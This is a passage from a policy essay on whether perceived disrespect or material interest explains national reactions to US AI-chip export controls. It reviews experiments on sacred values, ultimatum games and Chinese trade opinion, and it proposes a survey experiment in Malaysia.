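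Some of what Chinese officials said fits a status grievance. Both ministries complained that the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed, but that complaint could be about either a broken promise between equals or an expensive breach of a trade deal.

But if the Chinese leadership felt slighted, it showed little sign of it. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi met Trump at the airport, the first time he had done so for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. According to AsiaOne, the official Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chip controls. The same article quotes Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, who said that the Chinese see such noises as "a natural part of the relationship". This evidence is weaker because Xi was hosting 20 other economies that week and had strong reasons to look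 untroubled. Still, if he had felt humiliated, he could have sent someone else to the airport, as he had for earlier foreign leaders.

The timing may not have been meant as a message to China. AsiaOne describes an administration hurrying to close loopholes after a spying scandal forced out Nvidia's chief executive earlier that month. Chinese officials could have understood this and still resented the timing. If they did understand it, they would have learned less from the rule about how Washington regards China and more about American politics.

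The reply also can't account for the September result, because the complaint about discriminatory lists came on 12 November, before the US filed the rule. A defender of the status explanation would have to attribute that complaint to another slight, and could always find one, such as Bessent's "No. 2" or October's ban on DeepSeek in American government offices. If any unfriendly act within two months can cancel an offer of recognition, no failed offer will ever count against the status explanation. A defender would need to say beforehand which acts count as slights and how long their effects last.

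The two governments expect Trump and Xi to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. The US could use that meeting to run a much better test than any so far. It could give China its own category in the export rules and stop listing it with North Korea, while keeping every licence requirement and refusal in place and saying so publicly. If Chinese spokespeople then dropped the word "discriminatory" but kept complaining about supply chains, an observer could conclude that the listing had caused the complaint about discrimination but not the one about supply chains.

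## Experiments that vary respect and material payoff separately

If the US gave China its own export category in Miami, observers would still be comparing Chinese statements from different weeks, and any change might be due to something else that happened in between. An experimenter can avoid this problem by showing people different versions of one deal on the same day and assigning the versions at random.

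Masterson (2020), in *National Humiliation and International Conflict*, explains why historical cases are a poor guide to the effect of humiliation. When leaders talk of humiliation before a conflict, historians can't know whether the feeling shaped their choice or whether they were justifying a conflict they already wanted. Historians can also almost never find two cases that differ only in humiliation. An experiment can create that comparison by randomly assigning people to versions of a scenario that differ only in this respect. If the groups are large, each will have roughly the same proportions of nationalists, pacifists and chip engineers. If their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the difference between the versions is the cause.

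The versions may still differ in ways the experimenter did not intend, and respondents are usually citizens considering a hypothetical deal rather than the ministers who would decide on a real one.

### Peace deals in Israel and Palestine

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, came close to testing offers of recognition against offers of money. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed compromise on the issues in the survey, but some opposed it absolutely, a commitment that Ginges and colleagues call a *sacred value*. Among the settlers, 46% said the Jewish people could never give up part of the Land of Israel, however great the benefit. Some 54% of the students took this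 view of both Jerusalem and the refugees' right to return to their former homes in Israel, and around 80% of the refugees took it of the right of return.

Researchers wrote two hypothetical peace deals for each group. A random third of participants read the plain deal, another third read it with a material incentive, and the rest read it with a symbolic concession by the other side.

| Group | Plain deal, including two states | Material incentive | Symbolic concession |
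| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for wrongs done to them |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
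| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and absorbs no refugees | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up the right of return, which is sacred to them |
| Settlers | Israel recognises the right of return as legitimate but absorbs no refugees | Israelis live in peace and prosperity | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's historic right to the land |
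| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, and refugees settle only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity | Israel symbolically recognises the right of return as legitimate |

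The incentive made participants without a sacred value less angry and less inclined to support violence against the deal, as an economist would expect. Those with a sacred value became angrier and more supportive of violence when the deal included money or prosperity. This contrast appeared in every experiment with settlers and students, with p-values no higher than 0.0065. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.) Refugees with a sacred value also reacted badly to the incentive.

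The symbolic concessions reduced opposition among people with sacred values. They roughly halved the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust (odds ratio 0.518) and the odds that a refugee would feel "joy" at news of a suicide attack (0.519). They cut the odds that a settler would strongly support violence by three quarters (0.25). If 30% of the students had been intensely angry at the plain deal, for example, an odds ratio of 0.518 would have reduced that to about 18%.

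Some of the other results were weaker. The fall in settlers' average support for violence had a p-value of about 0.06, even with a one-tailed test, which is more lenient because it looks for an effect in only one direction. The researchers report that symbolic concessions reduced students' anger, but they don't report a fall in students' support for violence. They also didn't randomly assign who held a sacred value. People who held one may have differed from the others in religion or politics, so the experiment can't show that the sacred value itself caused their reaction.

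A symbolic concession could also have had material value, because a state that renounces its claim to the West Bank might be less likely to send its army back. Ginges and colleagues checked for this by asking participants whether they expected the deal to succeed, and the concessions did not seem to raise their confidence. This makes a purely material explanation unlikely.

Status is only one of the remaining explanations. The researchers predicted the result by reasoning that people want losses to be equal, and so would mind giving up something sacred less if the other side did too. That motive is closer to equity than to status. Israel's apology in the first student deal comes closest to offering respect alone, but the same sentence also recognised the Palestinians' right to a state.

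The reaction to money is a problem for the formula *aM* + *bS*. A payment should reduce the material loss *M* and leave the loss of rank *S* unchanged, but if people take the payment as an attempt to buy them, *S* rises. Suppose the US offered Poland more chips in return for accepting tier 2. If Polish officials thought their place among America's closest allies was not for sale, the offer could increase their opposition. Material interest alone would not easily explain why a better offer met more resistance, unless the officials suspected a trick.

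### Iran's nuclear programme

Some of the same researchers tested whether threats backfire as well. For *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (2010), Dehghani, Atran and colleagues recruited 1,997 Iranians online, a little over half of them living in Iran. In the basic deal, Iran and Israel would both give up their nuclear programmes and surrender their facilities to the UN. Another version added $40 billion for Iran, and a third threatened more UN sanctions if Iran refused. The deal concerned nuclear energy for 1,418 participants and nuclear weapons for the other 579.

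Only 14% said that Iran should not give up nuclear energy no matter how great the benefits, and 13% said the same of nuclear weapons. Among the 14%, adding money or a threat to the deal lowered approval and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians. Participants' suspicion that the deal was misleading did not explain this effect. The researchers found no such effect for weapons.

The distinction between energy and weapons corrected a flaw in an earlier study by the same group, which had asked 75 Iranians about the "nuclear program" in general. In *Iranian Nukes* (2010), the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected to a Newsweek article based on that study. It pointed out that incentives to give up weapons could still work if Iranians held only peaceful enrichment sacred. It also thought the article made too much of the 11% with a sacred value. Because that 11% was eight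 people, the first estimate of the backfire effect came from comparing two very small groups.

The larger study partly supports these critics, because money didn't backfire for weapons. But it doesn't show that energy and weapons differ. Only 75 people held weapons sacred, so the study could easily have missed an effect among them. The difference between the energy and weapons effects was not statistically significant for either anger (p = 0.067) or approval (p = 0.55). Even the drop in approval for the energy deal was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.041).

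Participants thought Iran needed nuclear energy more than weapons in order to be treated with respect. This fits a status motive, but none of the deals offered Iran respect, so the experiment did not test whether respect would have softened opposition. Atran, Ginges and Medin worked on both the Iranian and the Israeli-Palestinian experiments, so the Iranian result is not a fully independent replication.

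### Refusing money in private

Laboratory games give people a financial reason to accept an insulting offer. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Someone offered $2 out of $10 might refuse to punish the proposer or make the outcome equal.

In *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009), Yamagishi and colleagues used an *impunity game*, in which a responder who refuses an offer gets nothing but the proposer keeps the larger share. Refusing loses the responder money and makes the outcome less equal, so neither material interest nor a wish for equal shares explains it. Yet 30–40% of responders refused unfair offers, compared with 60–70% in the ultimatum game. The rate was similar when proposers would never learn about the refusal, so responders were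 not refusing to send them a message.

Turning down money in the ultimatum game is much easier to interpret than China's response to the H20, because accepting the money creates no dependence and there is no domestic industry to protect. In *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence* (2012), Yamagishi's group interpreted refusal as a way to avoid having an inferior status imposed on oneself. People who refused unfair offers were no more generous or cooperative in other games, which counts against a general concern for fairness as the explanation.

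Later results are mixed. *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* also found some refusals in private, but significantly more in public. Another laboratory found far fewer refusals. Its responders refused 33% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game but only 6.5% in the impunity game, even though they said unfair offers made them angrier in the impunity game. Responders who generally cared more about others' payoffs refused more often in the ultimatum game, which supports the fairness explanation that Yamagishi's group rejected.

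The difference may come from how the laboratories arranged the offers. In the experiment with few refusals, real proposers made every offer without knowing which game they were in, and each person played 48 rounds. Some people seem willing to give up money to reject an insulting offer, but it is unclear whether they are a third of participants or a small minority.

### Fear of losing status

Jonathan Renshon's *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015) tested whether worry about status makes people waste money. The participants were 77 officials and military officers, most of them American, on a leadership course at Harvard, and 64 people of similar backgrounds from the Boston area. Renshon randomly assigned each participant to write about a situation at work in which they might lose status, one in which they might gain it, or a typical day.

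They then played a game about fighting for an island. Each player started with half the island and 100 soldiers worth 10 cents each, and could stop at any time and keep the money for the remaining soldiers. A player who captured the whole island would have won $200, but Renshon set up the game so that players steadily lost ground, and nobody won. He used the amount they spent before giving up to measure how long they persisted with a losing policy.

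Those who had written about losing status spent more on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect did depend significantly on power, which Renshon measured partly by how many people a participant had managed. After writing about losing status, people with little power spent more and powerful people spent less. In the abstract, Renshon nevertheless reports "strong evidence" that fear of losing status impairs decisions, which describes the less powerful participants better than the whole sample. Renshon did not randomly assign power, so something else about the powerful participants might explain why they spent less.

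The essay was also about a person's own standing at work. Renshon argues that leaders identify with their country so strongly that they feel threats to its status as threats to their own. This may be true of a president, but a trade official could feel secure at work and still resent the country's placement in tier 2, or feel insecure at work and not mind the placement.

Masterson's experiments varied humiliation and cost separately. Participants wrote either an essay meant to make them feel humiliated or a neutral one, then read about a crisis in which using force would be very costly or not very costly. High costs reduced support for force less among participants who wrote the humiliation essay than among those who wrote the neutral one. The same thing happened in a laboratory game where attacking cost players real money.

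Humiliation made people care less about material loss, so in the formula the weight *a* on that loss falls when *S* rises, and the effects of *S* and material loss don't simply add up. If governments react the same way, a government that refuses useful chips after an insult may be undervaluing them at that moment, and the gain it gives up would overstate how much it would normally sacrifice for respect.

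### Chinese opinion on American restrictions

Steinberg and Tan (2022), in *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, ran experiments in China during the trade war that began in 2018. In each of three online surveys, they asked around 3,000 people whether China should raise or lower its trade barriers. Participants answered on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher numbers meant more open trade. Some first read a reminder that the US had raised its own barriers.

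In April 2019, the reminder lowered average support for open trade by about two-thirds of a point, from 6.6, and doubled the share who favoured protection from 13% to 26%. The reminder lowered support for open trade by 0.7 points that summer and by 0.9 points in 2021. In parallel experiments on technology, people who read about American restrictions on high-tech products were much less likely to favour cooperating with foreign firms.

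Steinberg and Tan explain this by reciprocity. People want to retaliate against the country that restricted trade, and they also become less cooperative towards everyone. In the 2021 survey, the wish to raise barriers against the US accounted for only about 9% of the effect on general trade attitudes. The question order could have made this estimate too low, but they think the true share is probably below 40%. The rest might come from resentment, a belief that nobody follows free-trade rules any more, or a new fear of depending on foreigners. Steinberg and Tan did not try to separate these motives, so the result is compatible with both status grievance and material interest.

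The summer 2019 survey included a closer test of status. Some participants read that the US had raised tariffs on all its major trading partners. Others read that the US had singled China out by raising tariffs on it the most and cancelling increases for other countries. Average support for open trade was 3.64 in the first group and 3.50 in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.19).

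If being singled out hurt Chinese pride, we might expect a larger drop. But a material motive should also have made the drop larger, because being singled out puts Chinese exporters at a disadvantage. The US had also blacklisted Huawei two months earlier, so participants in both groups probably felt singled out already. Mentioning World Trade Organization rules had a clearer effect. People who read about the general tariffs were 0.4 points more supportive of open trade if they also read that retaliating would break those rules.

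The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reports a newer survey of 2,506 Chinese adults, conducted with Emory University between October 2025 and January 2026. The relevant question asked for a forecast, although the title suggests a demand for respect. About 57% predicted that the US and China would reach a balanced agreement with low tariffs on both sides, while 29% expected large American concessions and 5% large Chinese ones. The most popular reason for expecting a deal, chosen by 45%, was that tariffs cost both countries too much, and a person can predict a balanced deal for that reason without caring about China's rank.

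The survey also found that 62% wanted China to retaliate in a trade war even if this harmed its economy. This shows some willingness to accept economic harm, but respondents may have expected retaliation to bring a better deal. Asked how China should respond to continued limits on chip exports, 40% chose restricting rare earths, 35% chose investing more in Chinese chipmaking, 21% chose getting around the limits through third countries, and 4% chose negotiating. The Carter Center suggests that the preference for rare-earth restrictions over investment may reflect frustration. It also notes that these restrictions had worked in 2025, so people interested only in getting chips could have made the same choice.

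This survey didn't give respondents different versions of a chip rule, so it can't show whether a more respectful rule would have changed their answers.

### From citizens to leaders

To conclude from these experiments that an insult will harden a government's position, we would need to make three more assumptions:

1. People react to a real insult to their country roughly as they do to an imaginary or personal one.
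2. Leaders feel the insult as citizens do, or have to follow citizens who feel it.
3. The reaction is strong enough to matter in negotiations that also involve money and security.

Steinberg and Tan have some evidence for the first assumption. Support for open trade among people who read no reminder fell by about two points between April and summer 2019, as the US sharply raised tariffs. That drop was about three times the effect of a reminder. But the tariffs also threatened Chinese incomes, so we can't attribute the drop to insult.

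The second assumption is doubtful for leaders' own feelings if Renshon is right that power protects people from fear of losing status. Renshon notes that an experiment with only ordinary participants would have overestimated the effect. Public pressure might still influence leaders. For example, China's government asked the public in 2018 how to respond to American tariffs, and later cited public opinion to justify retaliating.

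But governments also shape the opinion they cite. Since the early 1990s, Chinese state media have promoted a story of national humiliation by foreign powers, according to *How Do Narratives of Historical Victimization in China Shape National Identity*, a summary from Stanford's SCCEI research centre. In an experiment with 1,890 Chinese internet users, evoking this story made people more suspicious of foreign governments. Public anger may therefore result partly from a policy that leaders adopted for other reasons.

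A government can also limit the political damage of backing down by describing it as a victory. An experiment during the trade war, summarised on HKU's *Faculty members* page, found descriptions that did this for the Chinese government. These descriptions could fail when the US claimed victory in the same terms, even if the US had backed down. A face-saving concession may therefore work only if American officials don't boast about it afterwards.

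Evidence on the third assumption comes from *Sacred barriers to conflict resolution* (Atran, Axelrod and Davis, 2007), which reports how Israeli and Palestinian leaders responded to similar trade-offs. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected a deal without a right of return, and rejected it more firmly when it came with American aid, saying "we do not sell ourselves for any amount". He said an apology would be important, "but only as a beginning", because Palestinians had also lost houses and land. Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, was willing to consider a two-state deal if Palestinians recognised the Jewish people's right to a state, but he also wanted border changes that would put Israel's main airport out of range of shoulder-fired missiles.

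For these leaders, symbolic concessions opened negotiations but could not replace material terms. The researchers did not randomly assign the leaders to different offers. They also asked interviewees to verify their statements for publication, so the answers are public positions, although the researchers report that no off-the-record remarks contradicted them. But Iran later behaved similarly. In 2015 its government accepted limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief, while keeping an enrichment programme that it could present as recognition of its rights. Material incentives evidently did not prevent a deal, even if some Iranians found them offensive.

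### An experiment on AI controls

None of these experiments varied rank and chip supply separately. A new experiment that did so could ask 4,800 adults in Malaysia to imagine that, in 2030, the US limits Malaysia and many other countries to 50,000 advanced chips each. Ten countries are exempt because they passed a published customs test. All participants would read that the cap will stay the same for ten years and that the US has guaranteed data-centre loans, so that no label could raise the cost of borrowing.

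The experimenters would then randomly vary four other facts:

- Malaysian companies plan to buy either 10,000 chips or 100,000, so the cap either leaves room or binds.
- A rival country either depends on American chips and faces the same cap, or makes its own chips.
- The US either calls the capped countries "second-tier partners" in public or gives them no name.
- The US either follows its customs test exactly or exempts one country that failed in place of one that passed. Malaysia's own position is the same either way.

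Only the name changes how the US ranks Malaysia. The economic and security losses depend on Malaysia's plans and the rival's factories rather than on the terms of the US controls, because a lower cap for Malaysia or a special exemption for the rival could itself look like an insult.

Four facts with two versions each make 16 combinations, and 300 people would read each combination. Participants would rate their opposition to the rule from 0 to 10. Because a high rating costs them nothing, the experimenters would also give everyone 20 ringgit (about $5) and let them privately spend some of it on a petition against the rule. Those who had read about the "second-tier" name would then choose between dropping the name and raising Malaysia's cap by a percentage that varies randomly between participants.

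| Comparison | Status grievance | Economic interest | Security interest | Equity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malaysia plans to buy 100,000 chips, not 10,000 | No change | Opposition rises | No change, unless defence needs the chips | No change |
| The rival makes its own chips | No change | No change | Opposition rises | No change |
| The US uses the "second-tier" name | Opposition rises | No change | No change | No change |
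| The US breaks its own test for two other countries | No change | No change | No change | Opposition rises |
| Participants choose between dropping the name and a higher cap | They drop the name | They raise the cap, if it binds | They raise the cap, if it helps defence | No clear preference |

Participants will probably have several motives, so opposition may rise in more than one comparison. Their choices between remedies would show the relative strength of these motives. For example, if half of the participants preferred dropping the name to a 20% higher cap, the typical participant would value the two changes about equally. Comparing remedies this way would avoid the problem that protest has no natural unit.

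With 2,400 people on each side of a comparison and ratings with a standard deviation of 2 points, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.16 points. An interaction, such as the name mattering more when the cap binds, would have to be about 0.32 points to be detected with the same probability. The experiment could therefore miss an effect as small as the 0.14 points that Steinberg and Tan found for singling China out.

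A week earlier, the experimenters could ask participants whether any benefit would justify Malaysia accepting a lower rank than its partners. If Ginges and colleagues' result carries over to AI controls, those who say no should become more opposed when the US offers extra chips in return for accepting the name. To test this, the experimenters would need another randomly chosen group to receive that offer.

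A separate experiment could test whether remarks like Lutnick's provoke opposition through the insult or through the stated aim of making other countries dependent. One group would read a neutral memo saying that the US wants Malaysia to depend on its chips, another a rude joke about Malaysian engineers, a third both, and a fourth neither. If the memo alone raised opposition as much as the memo and joke together, fear of dependence would be enough to explain the increase. If the joke alone raised opposition, the experimenters would still need to check whether people took it as a sign that the US would later cut off supplies, since the Chinese experiment on humiliation shows that such messages can also increase suspicion.

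The most useful participants would be officials who handle trade, technology or defence, but there are few of them. With 200 officials, the experiment would probably detect an effect of the name only if it was about 0.8 points or more, five times the minimum for the citizens. Finding no clear effect among officials would therefore be weak evidence that they don't care about rank.
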